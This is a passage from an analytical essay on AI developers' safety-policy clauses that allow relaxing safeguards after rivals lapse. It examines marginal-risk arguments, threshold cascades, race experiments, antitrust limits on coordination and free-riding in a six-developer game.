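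OpenAI's clause covers AI self-improvement, the area of its framework most closely tied to this risk. But it is hard to see how OpenAI could drop its internal controls there and still meet its condition about overall risk.

### What a second unguarded model adds

Even for misuse, a second unguarded model can add users, reliability and capability. The effect of extra users is clearest for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes worsens a user's delusions or gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, so a rival's bad chatbot doesn't make another one harmless. Attackers can gain capability by combining models, for instance if one is better at planning an attack and the other at writing the code.

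A second unguarded model also makes the dangerous capability more reliably available. If A hosts the only unguarded model, A can end the danger by restoring its filters, or a government can force it to. Once D relaxes as well, both companies have to act. In the weakest-link row of the table above, protection would stay at 1 even if F returned to 8 points, because D had also dropped to 1. An open-weights release can't be reversed this way, so a single open release is a better reason to relax than a single lapse by a company that hosts its own model.

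D would also have to know that it had judged A's model correctly. Judging a model is hard even for the company that made it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. It would have known far less about a rival's model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open model adds little risk if it only copies abilities that are already cheap and easy to get, but notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what already exists.

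A company under pressure has a motive to judge itself favorably in these comparisons. GovAI argued that Anthropic would have had an incentive to call its added risk small even when it wasn't, if it had kept both its old promise to pause and its exception for careless rivals.

One rival's lapse can seem a better reason to relax when added risk is given as a percentage. Suppose developer D's model, without safeguards, would cause an expected 10 deaths a year. If existing models already cause 10, D would double the total. If rival A's lapse has raised that figure to 200, D would add only 5%, though its decision would still cause 10 expected deaths a year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating any increase in absolute terms, and points out that a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

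### Small steps from a moving baseline

A company can measure marginal risk against a fixed baseline or a moving one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper found that developers don't consistently specify which they use. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some developers also compare a model with human performance or with their own previous model.

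The choice of baseline matters a great deal over time. Suppose all six developers adopt the rule that a new model may be at most 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available, and each releases a model at the limit in turn. After six releases, the newest model is 1.8 times as risky as the one they started from (1.1⁶). After twelve, it is 3.1 times as risky, even though every company has followed the rule. If they had measured against the original model instead, no release could have been more than 1.1 times as risky as that model.

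*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, calls this "risk creep" in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* and adds that one irresponsible company can shift the baseline for everyone else.

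Even without a moving baseline, small increases in risk add up across companies. *marginal risk is bs*, an essay from the newsletter The Real AI, gives the example of ten companies that each add 1% in a month and together add 10%. It also points out that a company can make any increase look acceptable by splitting it into smaller steps.

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival gives some protection against this. If every developer made and kept that promise, none could undercut the company that lapsed first. But that company could keep weakening its safeguards, and the number of weakly protected models could keep growing.

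OpenAI and Anthropic both measure some risks against fixed baselines. OpenAI judges whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with biological weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons refers to the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release therefore doesn't stop a model from counting as dangerous under these tests. The company considers the rival's conduct later, when it decides how much protection a dangerous model needs.

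### How good is the marginal-risk argument?

Critics often compare AI developers with companies in other dangerous industries. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. *marginal risk is bs* gives the example of a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Running it would obviously not become acceptable because a second laboratory was equally careless. These analogies fit loss of control well, because each company or laboratory creates a danger of its own. They fit F's open release less well, since an attacker who already has F's model may not need D's.

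The best reply to the critics is that if F's model gives attackers everything they need, D's filters may do little except get in the way of honest biologists, and D could spend the money on something that would prevent more harm. The Frontier Model Forum also objects to fixed baselines, arguing that they would hold back careful developers while others went ahead and would ignore changes unrelated to AI. Its members would benefit from looser baselines, but the objection is reasonable, because it would be odd to keep guarding information for years after everyone had it.

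A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* also offered a reply for loss of control. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first to build one has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of disaster is 86.4% with two developers and 89.28% with three, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points. The essay's author agreed that one more developer adds less when disaster is already likely.

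But this reply depends on the very high starting risk. If each developer instead had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the third would add 0.98 percentage points to the total risk, almost as much as the first. So a company could use the reply to justify dropping its internal controls only if it thought disaster was already close to certain. It would then be strange to argue about its own small contribution instead of trying to get everyone to stop.

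The argument is also weak where one company's safeguards really do make no difference. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal disease. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet the worker would have been fine if all five had taken precautions. Some courts would hold every operator liable. Similarly, A and D may each be right that its own filters achieve little while the other's are off. If both can still restore their filters, it is better to try to get both to do so.

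One rival's lapse is therefore a good reason to relax only if the rival has made the capability permanently and widely available and D's model adds nothing to it. Even then, D should relax only the safeguards that the release has made useless. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers also prepare to reduce the combined risk from all models before it becomes unacceptable. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. That would let outsiders see the total risk rising, but it wouldn't stop the rise.

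### When falling behind becomes a reason

The competition argument depends much more on who has lapsed. If F lapses, the other five developers still have 95% of frontier compute, and D loses hardly any influence. If A and B lapse, the careful developers have only 45%, and D has more reason to fear that companies without safeguards will decide how AI develops. Compute is only a rough measure of influence, but it is better than the number of lapsed rivals. If A had 80% of the compute, its lapse alone could leave the careful developers with little say.

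Other careful companies may also be able to provide part of what D fears losing. The safety research that Anthropic fears losing is much like a best-shot good, because a method that one company publishes can help all the others. If A lapses while B and C keep their safeguards and stay near the frontier, B and C can still do research on the most capable models, and D can fall behind without the world losing much. D's case for relaxing is stronger if B and C lapse too, or if they keep their findings secret.

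D would also have to count the risk it creates by relaxing. If it drops its internal controls to keep up with A, it adds its own risk of losing control of a model to the risk A already poses. Relaxing makes sense only if D expects to use its position to reduce the danger by more than it adds, and companies are likely to overrate the good they would do with more influence.

A developer should be especially wary of relaxing its safeguards when its rivals haven't lapsed but it expects them to. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies include the risk they expect from competitors in their estimates, each may behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will. Every developer could then drop its safeguards even though none wanted to go first.

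## How does one lapse spread, and does a higher threshold stop it?

D's trigger can fire even if none of its rivals is trying to gain an advantage. An engineer at B might switch off the wrong monitor, C might release a model that turns out to be more dangerous than its tests suggested, or D might misread what E has done. A count threshold should help with such accidents, since unconnected accidents rarely happen together. How much it helps depends on whether the accidents are unconnected and on which triggers the other developers have chosen.

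### Lapses that happen by chance

Suppose that each year, each of D's five rivals has a 10% chance of either lapsing or being wrongly judged by D to have lapsed. This figure is an assumption, because nobody has measured the real one. Suppose also that these chances are independent, so a lapse by A doesn't make one by B more likely.

The probability that none of the five rivals lapses during the year is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A single-lapse trigger fires in every other case, so the probability that it fires is about 0.41.

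With k = 2, D also ignores years with exactly one lapse. Any of the five rivals could lapse while the other four don't, so the probability of such a year is 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.32805. Subtracting that as well leaves 0.08146, or about 0.08. With k = 3, D also ignores years with exactly two lapses. There are ten possible pairs of rivals, so the probability of such a year is 10 × 0.1² × 0.9³ = 0.0729, and subtracting it leaves about 0.009.

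If every year started afresh, a trigger that required one lapse would fire about once every two and a half years, one that required two (k = 2) about once every 12 years, and one that required three (k = 3) about once every 117 years. Raising the threshold from one lapse to two accounts for most of the absolute reduction in how often the trigger fires.

But if rivals that drop their safeguards never restore them, lapses accumulate and can eventually meet even a high threshold. After five years, each rival would have a 41% chance of having lapsed, and the chance that at least three of the five had done so would be 33%. If every lapse ended within the year, the chance of meeting the k = 3 threshold at any time in those five years would be only 4%. D's clause should therefore count only ongoing lapses, and D should remove a rival from the count once the rival restores its safeguards or D finds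 that it counted the rival by mistake.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Developers sell to the same customers, buy the same chips and follow the same news. A cheap new training method could put them all under pressure at once, or a government could tell them that it no longer cares about safeguards. Suppose such a shock happens in 5% of years and raises every rival's chance of lapsing to 60%. To keep the average chance at 10%, the chance in an ordinary year must fall to about 7.4%, because 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.074 ≈ 0.1.

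| D's trigger | Fires in an ordinary year | Fires in a shock year | Average, with shocks | If lapses are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| k = 2 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| k = 3 | 0.004 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.009 |

Each rival is as likely to lapse as before, but lapses now tend to fall in the same year. This makes the single-lapse trigger (k = 1) slightly less likely to fire, because several lapses in one year set it off only once, but it makes the k = 3 trigger more than four times as likely to fire. Raising k from 1 to 3 cuts the chance of firing by a factor of about 48 when lapses are independent, but by a factor of only about nine when there are shocks. About nine in ten of the years in which the k = 3 trigger fires are shock years.

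A high threshold therefore protects well against unconnected accidents but much less well against pressure on the whole industry. If a shock really has led three rivals to drop their safeguards, D's threshold has been met in the situation D wrote it for. But if D tests its rivals' filters with a faulty method, it might conclude on the same day that A, B and C have all lapsed. D would then be counting one error as three lapses, and its threshold would give it almost no protection. It could guard against this by requiring independent evidence of each lapse.

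### Why the whole set of thresholds matters

D's own lapse would also count towards its rivals' triggers. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied such cascades using the example of a riot. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must join before that person does. People with a threshold of 0, whom he calls instigators, will riot alone.

Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. He then replaces the person with threshold 1 by someone with threshold 2. The first person still breaks the window, but no one else will join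 a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The two crowds differ by only one person, but a newspaper would probably describe the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

A developer's threshold, k, is the number of rivals that must lapse before it does, so a developer with a threshold of 0 will lapse whatever its rivals do. If six developers each lapse as soon as their thresholds allow, we can find how far a cascade goes by starting with the number that have lapsed, counting the developers whose thresholds are no higher than that number, and repeating with each new count until it stops changing.

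| Thresholds of the six developers | How many have lapsed after each round | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 6 | All six lapse |
| 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 5, 6 | All six lapse |
| 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 1, 1 | Only the first lapses |

In the top row, the first lapse leads both developers with a threshold of 1 to relax their safeguards, and those three lapses lead everyone else to do the same. If one of those two developers moves from 1 to 2, the cascade takes a round longer but still reaches everyone, because the other still follows the first company and provides the second lapse needed to continue the cascade. If both move to 2, nobody follows the first company.

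The average threshold is a poor guide to how far a lapse spreads. It rises only from 1.5 to 1.67 to 1.83 across the three rows. A group with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 has a much higher average, 2.5, yet all six companies lapse, because each lapse releases exactly one more company. A cascade stops when it reaches a gap in the thresholds, a point where too few companies have lapsed to release another.

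This limits what a developer can achieve by raising its own threshold. If the company with a threshold of 3 in the top row moved to 5, the other five would still lapse, meeting its new threshold, and it would follow one round later than before. If both companies with a threshold of 1 moved to 2, they would protect the whole group, even though a threshold of 2 is not especially demanding.

Granovetter's larger examples show how sudden the change can be. He gave 100 people thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the spread is small, only about six people end up rioting. Once the standard deviation, a measure of the spread, passes about 12.2, nearly everyone does. The average is the same, but the wider spread gives just enough people low thresholds to set off the rest. A group of developers could likewise become unstable because the gap between its most and least cautious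 members had widened.

### One developer with a low threshold

The table combines the probabilities for D's trigger and Granovetter's chain. It shows the chance that all six developers end up without safeguards if each has an independent 10% chance of lapsing for its own reasons in a given year and the others then relax whenever their triggers allow.

| Triggers in the group | Chance that all six lapse in a year |
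|---|---|
| All six use k = 1 | 0.47 |
| Five use k = 2, one uses k = 1 | 0.41 |
| All six use k = 2 | 0.11 |
| Four use k = 3, two use k = 1 | 0.34 |
| Five use k = 3, one uses k = 1 | 0.08 |
| All six use k = 3 | 0.02 |
| Four use k = 4, two use k = 1 | 0.05 |

A single company with k = 1 removes most of the benefit of k = 2 for everyone else. If any of the other five lapses, that company follows, and two lapses are enough for the remaining four to relax their safeguards too. The group avoids collapse only if none of the five lapses, which has a probability of 0.59, so the chance of collapse is 0.41. The five companies' tolerance for one lapse helps only when the k = 1 company is the only one to lapse.

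If the other five companies use k = 3, they can tolerate an accidental lapse and the company that copies it. If two companies use k = 1, any lapse by one of the other four brings the total to three, so k = 3 is no longer enough. Those four would need k = 4 to tolerate one lapse among themselves.

This matters because OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's matching commitment both have k = 1. The table assumes that a developer must relax once its threshold is met, but neither policy requires this. For any given chance of a first lapse, the real chance of a complete collapse should therefore be well below the table's figures. The comparison between rows is still useful. A third developer that adopted k = 2 would do little to steady the industry while two large rivals could both relax in response to the first lapse.

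Granovetter also let some people count for more than others. In one example, 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting, and a person with a threshold of 50% would not join if everyone counted equally. But the person knows 20 of the crowd, 15 of them rioters, and gives friends twice the weight of strangers. The rioters then make up 63 of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. A developer that pays special attention to its closest competitor could behave in the same way. If D has a threshold of 2 but counts a lapse by A as two, D will relax its safeguards after A's lapse alone.

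### Hidden lapses and lapses that end

A developer reacts to the lapses it knows about, which may differ from the lapses that have happened. Granovetter points out that people who have made an unpopular choice may hide it, so others whose thresholds have been reached don't act. Suppose A, B and C have each secretly stopped monitoring their most capable models. D, with k = 3, keeps its safeguards because it thinks everyone else is keeping theirs. If a journalist then reveals all three lapses, D reaches its threshold at once and relaxes its safeguards. Secrecy has delayed the cascade, but D has had no chance to respond to the lapses one by one.

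People may also be unable to count precisely. In Granovetter's example, someone with a threshold of 17% who can't tell 15% from 20% will in effect act at 15%. Similarly, if D can't tell whether two or three rivals have lapsed, a clause with k = 3 may work like one with k = 2. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation would prevent this if D applied it to each rival separately.

In Granovetter's simplest model, nobody who has joined the riot goes home. Developers can restore their safeguards, so suppose each of the six must do so whenever the number of lapsed rivals falls below its threshold. In the group with thresholds 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, all six have lapsed. If the company that started the cascade restores its safeguards, each of the other five still sees four lapsed rivals, which is more than any of their thresholds, so none of them has to follow. Several companies would have to restore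 their safeguards together to reverse the cascade.

The clearest advantage of k = 2 over k = 1 is protection against short, isolated mistakes. Suppose all six developers use k = 1 and decide each month based on what their rivals did the month before. A drops a safeguard by mistake. The next month, A has seen no rival lapse, so it restores the safeguard, but the other five have seen A's lapse and relax. The month after that, A sees five lapsed rivals and relaxes again, while each of the five sees that the other four have lapsed and stays relaxed. All six are now stuck without safeguards because of a mistake that A corrected within a month. With k = 2, the other five would have kept their safeguards after A's lapse, and A would have restored its own the next month.

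### When developers expect a collapse

In Granovetter's model, rioters respond to what others have already done. He contrasts this with game theory, where everyone usually decides at the same time, based on what they expect others to do. Developers can respond to both their rivals' past actions and the actions they expect, and those expectations can speed up a cascade or start one that would not otherwise have happened.

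In the earlier group with thresholds of 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, the developer with a threshold of 3 sees the first company lapse. If it has read its rivals' policies, it can work out that two more will lapse in the next round and the rest soon after. It would lose some ground by keeping its safeguards until then, and the outcome would be the same. Its managers may decide to relax immediately, or to start preparing a model without the usual safeguards so that it is ready when the threshold is reached. Either way, the company would be acting after one lapse, although its policy requires three.

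The same reasoning can cause a collapse in a group that should have been stable. With thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3, one lapse leads nobody else to relax. Suppose B, which has a threshold of 2, wrongly believes that C will follow the first developer. B expects to see two lapses soon, so it relaxes early. B's lapse is the second, so the three other developers with a threshold of 2 relax too, and then the last one does. B will probably conclude that it was right to expect a collapse, although its own lapse caused it.

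A developer can reduce this danger by publishing its threshold in plain terms and counting only lapses that have already happened. Anthropic's October 2024 policy also covered imminent lapses. Acting on a forecast may be reasonable when a rival has announced a release date, but allowing it also lets a developer act on a guess, and other developers may be guessing what that developer expects. If a lapse must be confirmed before it counts, each step in the cascade has to follow an actual lapse. However, a company that expects its rivals to lapse can still rewrite its policy.

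### What people do in experiments

The calculations above assume that companies relax when their triggers allow it. Experiments can test whether people respond to rivals in this way. The one closest to AI is the stylised race mentioned earlier, from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, July 2026). Participants were recruited online and put in pairs, with each playing a company developing a technology. In every round, they chose between Safe and Unsafe development after seeing what the other had done before.

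Unsafe development moved a player forward by 1.5 steps, against one step for Safe, and also paid more in every round:

| | Opponent plays Safe | Opponent plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You play Safe | You earn 1 | You earn 0.6 |
| You play Unsafe | You earn 2.4 | You earn 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone further won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they tied. A winner could still lose everything earned in the race in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

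The data did not support the main predictions that Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People played Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. They did play Unsafe more often when the maximum risk was 10%, a version the researchers added later.

They then looked for other patterns, using 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. The most consistent was that people were more likely to play Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the two fullest versions of the analysis, an opponent's Unsafe move raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9 for a player who had just played Safe and was in an average position in the race. (The estimated coefficients were 0.64 and 0.61, and e^0.64 ≈ 1.9.)

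That looks like the first step of a cascade, but the finding came from an exploratory analysis. In the statistical model that the researchers had registered in advance, the effect was smaller and fell just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). They also warn that each choice depends on the whole history of the race, so the result doesn't show that one Unsafe move caused the next. The game's payoffs also differ from those in the situation that worries AI developers. Two players who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each per round, twice what they earned if both chose Safe, and the risk of a setback fell only on the player who had taken it. If two AI companies both drop their safeguards, they may put everyone else at risk too. Concern for others therefore gave players less reason to hold back than it should give a real company.

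The experiment also can't compare k = 1 with k = 2, because each player had only one opponent and so never had a second to wait for. Someone who copies an Unsafe opponent in a pair might or might not copy one Unsafe player out of five.

Cooperation is probably harder among several players than between two. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, had groups of different sizes play repeated games in which each person gains by defecting but everyone does better if all cooperate. They kept the main payoffs the same across group sizes so that the game's design would not give larger groups a stronger temptation to defect. Cooperation still fell as the groups grew. This suggests that results from pairs may overstate how well six developers would cooperate, though it doesn't show which threshold they would use.

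*How many bad apples does it take to spoil the whole barrel?* (Kerr and colleagues, 2009) comes closer to the question of how many lapses a group can tolerate. Earlier work had suggested that a few uncooperative people influence a group more than the same number of cooperative ones. The paper's two studies varied how many uncooperative members a group was likely to have, and examined whether the threat of excluding such members kept the others cooperating. The threat stopped people from following a few bad apples, but not when there were many, such as a majority. It may have worked better in smaller groups.

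In a group of six, that fits a threshold somewhere in the middle better than k = 1 or k = 5, since people tolerated a few defectors but gave up when there were many. But they tolerated a few when the group could expel defectors, and AI developers have no easy way to expel each other. They could perhaps exclude a company from arrangements such as the Frontier Model Forum's scheme for sharing safety information, a much milder penalty than removal from the market. Without some threat of exclusion, a single lapse may spread more easily than the study suggests.

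A third kind of experiment tests what happens when one careless participant can spoil the result for everyone. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), people repeatedly played games in which everyone's payoff depended partly on the lowest choice in the group. This is the weakest-link rule from the discussion of marginal risk.

An example with made-up numbers shows how one lapse can spread. Six companies each choose a safety level from 1 to 7, and each company's score is twice the lowest level anyone chose, minus its own level. If all six choose 7, each scores 14 − 7 = 7. If all six choose 1, each scores 1. If five choose 7 and one chooses 1, the five score −5 each and the other scores 1. No company gains by choosing 1 while the others choose 7, because it would have scored 7 by joining them. But a company that expects even one other to choose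 1 does best to choose 1 as well.

The players in the real experiments had the same difficulty. *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) notes that they were uncertain only about what the others would choose. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) also used this uncertainty to explain patterns in their behaviour that standard theories of how players settle on an outcome did not explain. Economists have often cited the experiments as evidence that groups can easily get stuck with a result that is worse for everyone, though they disagree about how common this is.

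This supports the worry about early moves, since players who doubt each other can give up on the best outcome even when nobody has a reason to cheat. It is less clear that a higher threshold would solve the problem. In the made-up example, a company that keeps choosing 7 after another has dropped to 1 loses 5 points a round and improves nobody's result. Continuing to choose 7 helps only if the lapse was a mistake or will soon end. D would therefore have much more reason to wait if B had misconfigured a filter than if F had published a dangerous model that anyone could keep. The comparison with this game does not hold for risks that add up across companies, such as loss of control.

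None of these experiments tested companies with different written triggers. They make it plausible that people respond to a rival's unsafe choice, and that fear of what others will do can be enough to end cooperation. They don't show that a threshold of k = 2 or k = 3 would stop a lapse from spreading in an industry of six companies.

### Can developers agree on their thresholds?

One company with a low threshold can undo the caution of the others, so it would make sense for developers to choose their thresholds together. All six could sign an agreement to keep their safeguards until at least three of them had lapsed, with a common test for what counts as a lapse. Such an agreement could break antitrust law in the United States.

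Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat some kinds as illegal per se, without considering the reasons behind them. Agreements to restrict output usually fall into this group. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a court could see a coordinated pause this way, because competitors would be promising each other not to develop or release products.

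An agreement on thresholds would have the same problem whenever the safeguard was a delay in release. If D promised A and B not to release a model until three companies had lapsed, it would be agreeing with its competitors to keep a product off the market. A promise to keep filters on a model D was already selling would look less like a limit on output, so it should be easier to defend. Most serious safety policies include both kinds of promise.

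The details that would make the agreement work would also make it easier to challenge in court. Felstead points out that a plaintiff would use commitments, duties to notify, checks on compliance and penalties for defecting to prove that an agreement existed. A vague understanding would be harder to prove, but each developer would have to guess the others' thresholds.

Defenders of an agreement could reply that AI is a special case and that a court should at least apply the rule of reason. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites as precedent a Supreme Court case about college sports, in which the court accepted that teams have to agree on some rules to have a game at all. Courts may also hesitate to condemn a type of agreement they have little experience with. The argument might be stronger if an independent auditor ran objective tests and made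 a separate contract with each developer, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

Even under the rule of reason, courts may not accept safety as a defence. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an association of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding because it said price competition would endanger the public. A company's lawyers also have to consider what a lawsuit could cost. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue even if the federal government approves of the arrangement, and private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses.

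The government could make this kind of cooperation easier. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and several respondents have asked them to protect joint work on AI safety. The agencies could issue new guidance on when they would apply the rule of reason to such an agreement, but it wouldn't bind the states or private plaintiffs. A law that required developers to stop at certain capability thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, because developers would be obeying the law rather than agreeing among themselves to stop. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely one in the near future.

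Developers can also act separately. A company that decides by itself to pause raises little antitrust concern because there is no agreement, and the same reasoning should cover a company that decides by itself to raise its threshold. The decision would have to be independent, since courts can find an agreement that nobody wrote down. Felstead accepts Anthropic's point that a pause by one company would achieve little, but a change of threshold by the right company can achieve a good deal more. In the group with thresholds 0, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, the developer with a threshold of 1 could read the other five policies, see that the first lapse would spread to the rest only if it lapsed too, and move to 2 without asking anyone.

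## Does tolerating a lapse invite others to free-ride?

A company free-rides when it benefits from other companies' safeguards without maintaining its own. If developers relax their safeguards only after more than one rival does (a threshold above k = 1), one company's accidental lapse is less likely to spread through the industry, but a company could lapse deliberately without prompting the others to follow.

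### A game with six developers

A small repeated game illustrates the trade-off. The numbers are invented, and only the pattern matters. In every round, each of the six developers either keeps its safeguards or lapses. Each developer that keeps them adds 1 to the payoff of all six, including itself, because fewer disasters are good for the whole industry. Keeping them also lowers its own payoff by 2.5. Each developer therefore gets 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 per round if all six keep their safeguards, and 0 if all six lapse.

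A developer that lapses saves 2.5 and loses the 1 that its own safeguards brought it, so it is 1.5 better off that round, whatever the others do. Each of the other five is 1 worse off. Schelling (1973) studied collective action problems of this kind in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, which begins with ice hockey players who went without helmets. One player admitted that this was foolish, but the others didn't wear them either. He said that everybody would wear one without complaint if the league insisted.

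Suppose there is no league, and the developers rely on their triggers. They all relax their safeguards as soon as k developers have lapsed, with the same k for everyone, and never restore them. Then k − 1 developers can lapse without any response. If they do, the remaining 7 − k holders each get 7 − k − 2.5 = 4.5 − k per round.

Each holder now sees exactly k − 1 lapsed rivals. If it lapses as well, every other holder sees k, so they all relax in the next round and everyone gets 0 from then on. The holder would gain 1.5 once and lose 4.5 − k in every later round. Its choice depends on w, the weight it puts on the next round's payoff compared with this one's. With w = 0.9, a payoff of 100 next round is worth 90 now. A payoff of 1 in every later round is worth w/(1 − w) now, so the holder keeps its safeguards if

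(4.5 − k) × w/(1 − w) ≥ 1.5, which simplifies to w ≥ 1.5/(6 − k).

| Threshold | Lapses tolerated | Each holder gets | Each tolerated free-rider gets | Smallest w at which holders stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0 | 3.5 | – | 0.30 |
| k = 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.375 |
| k = 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| k = 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 |
| k = 5 | 4 | −0.5 | 2 | None |

The temptation to lapse is the same in every row. Holders need more patience at higher thresholds because they have less to lose if the arrangement ends. At k = 5, the two remaining holders would be better off if nobody had safeguards, so no amount of patience keeps them from lapsing.

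In practice, w depends partly on how quickly developers discover a lapse, because a round lasts as long as a developer can lapse before others respond. Suppose a developer values each month at 95% of the one before. If its rivals would notice a lapse within a month, w is 0.95 and every threshold up to k = 4 can work. If they would take six months, w falls to about 0.74 (0.95⁶), which is just too low for k = 4. If they would take a year, w is 0.54, barely enough for k = 3. High thresholds therefore need better monitoring than low ones, even though they are meant to be more forgiving.

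The free-riders also make the group poorer. Every lapse takes 1 from each of the six developers and saves the one that lapses 2.5, so the group loses 3.5 overall. The six get 21 between them if nobody lapses and 10.5 if three do, before counting any harm to the public.

### Who gets to lapse?

The table assumes that the right number of developers have lapsed, but it doesn't show which ones. Under k = 2, the one free-rider gets 5 per round and the other five get 2.5 each. All six would like to be the free-rider, and whoever lapses first gets that place.

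Suppose all six developers have one chance to lapse, at the same moment and without knowing what the others will do, and w is 0.9. A developer that lapses alone gets 5 per round, worth 50 in total. If nobody lapses, each gets 3.5 per round, worth 35 in total. If two or more lapse, the trigger is met and everyone gets 0 from the next round onwards. In one equilibrium, each developer lapses with a probability of about 13%, because at that probability lapsing and holding are worth the same. The chance that at least two lapse and the arrangement collapses is then about 17%.

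Under k = 1, a developer that expected its rivals to keep their safeguards would have no such reason to gamble. It would earn 5 once and then nothing by lapsing alone, compared with 35 for keeping its own safeguards. So k = 2 prevents one accident from making every developer drop its safeguards, but it creates a danger that two companies will lapse to gain the same advantage.

Michael Taylor, a political theorist, described this problem in *The Possibility of Cooperation* (1987). In his repeated games, people who cooperate only if enough others do can keep cooperation going when each of them is needed. If there are more of them than necessary, one can drop out without ending cooperation, and they may compete to be the one who does. Taylor compared this to the game of Chicken, in which each driver wants the other to swerve. A developer could try to win by committing early to relaxing its safeguards,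 for instance by announcing a release date or dismissing the staff who ran them. Its rivals would then have to choose between accepting its lapse and ending the arrangement.

Schelling considered cases in which it is best for a few people to stay out. Almost everyone needs a vaccination to stop a disease from spreading, but the last few people may face more risk from the vaccine than they would remove by taking it. A group in that position could draw lots, take turns, or have those who stay out compensate the rest. None of these solutions suits the six developers. If they took turns under k = 2, with a different one lapsing each round, each would average about 2.9 per round, less than the 3.5 it would get if nobody lapsed. The clause tolerates one lapse only because it has to allow for mistakes, and the developers would do best if none of them lapsed.

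A clearer rule could discourage free-riding by tolerating a lapse that the rival admits and is correcting, and counting a deliberate one immediately. The developer would again have to judge what happened inside another company, but some lapses are plainly deliberate, such as advertising an unfiltered model for six months.

### Would the remaining holders carry out the threat?

A trigger deters lapses only if rivals believe the developer will act on it. Suppose k lapses have just occurred, so each developer that still has its safeguards is free to relax them. These developers could also ignore the trigger and all keep their safeguards.

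| Threshold just met | Holders left | Each gets if they carry on | Each gets if they relax |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| k = 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| k = 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| k = 4 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |

With k = 1, 2 or 3, the holders lose by relaxing. They gain only at k = 4. After a single lapse under k = 1, the five holders could talk and notice that following their own policies would lose them 2.5 each per round. If the company that lapsed expected them to notice this, the threat would not have deterred it.

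The strict threats are still credible, because a holder that expects the other four to relax does best to relax too. Otherwise it would give up 2.5 for safeguards that bring it only 1. The threat fails only if the holders can coordinate on ignoring it. But the same reasoning would apply after the second and third lapses, so a group that always forgave when forgiving was worthwhile would end up behaving as if it had k = 4, whatever its stated policies.

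Schelling's analysis explains why the change comes there. He asked how many people must cooperate before they are better off than if nobody had, even though others benefit for free. In the six-developer game the answer is three, because two holders get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 each and three get 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 each. (Schelling also calls this number k, but his k counts the people who cooperate.) A threshold of k = 4 tolerates three lapses, which leaves three holders. A fourth lapse leaves two, who are worse off than if nobody had kept the safeguards.

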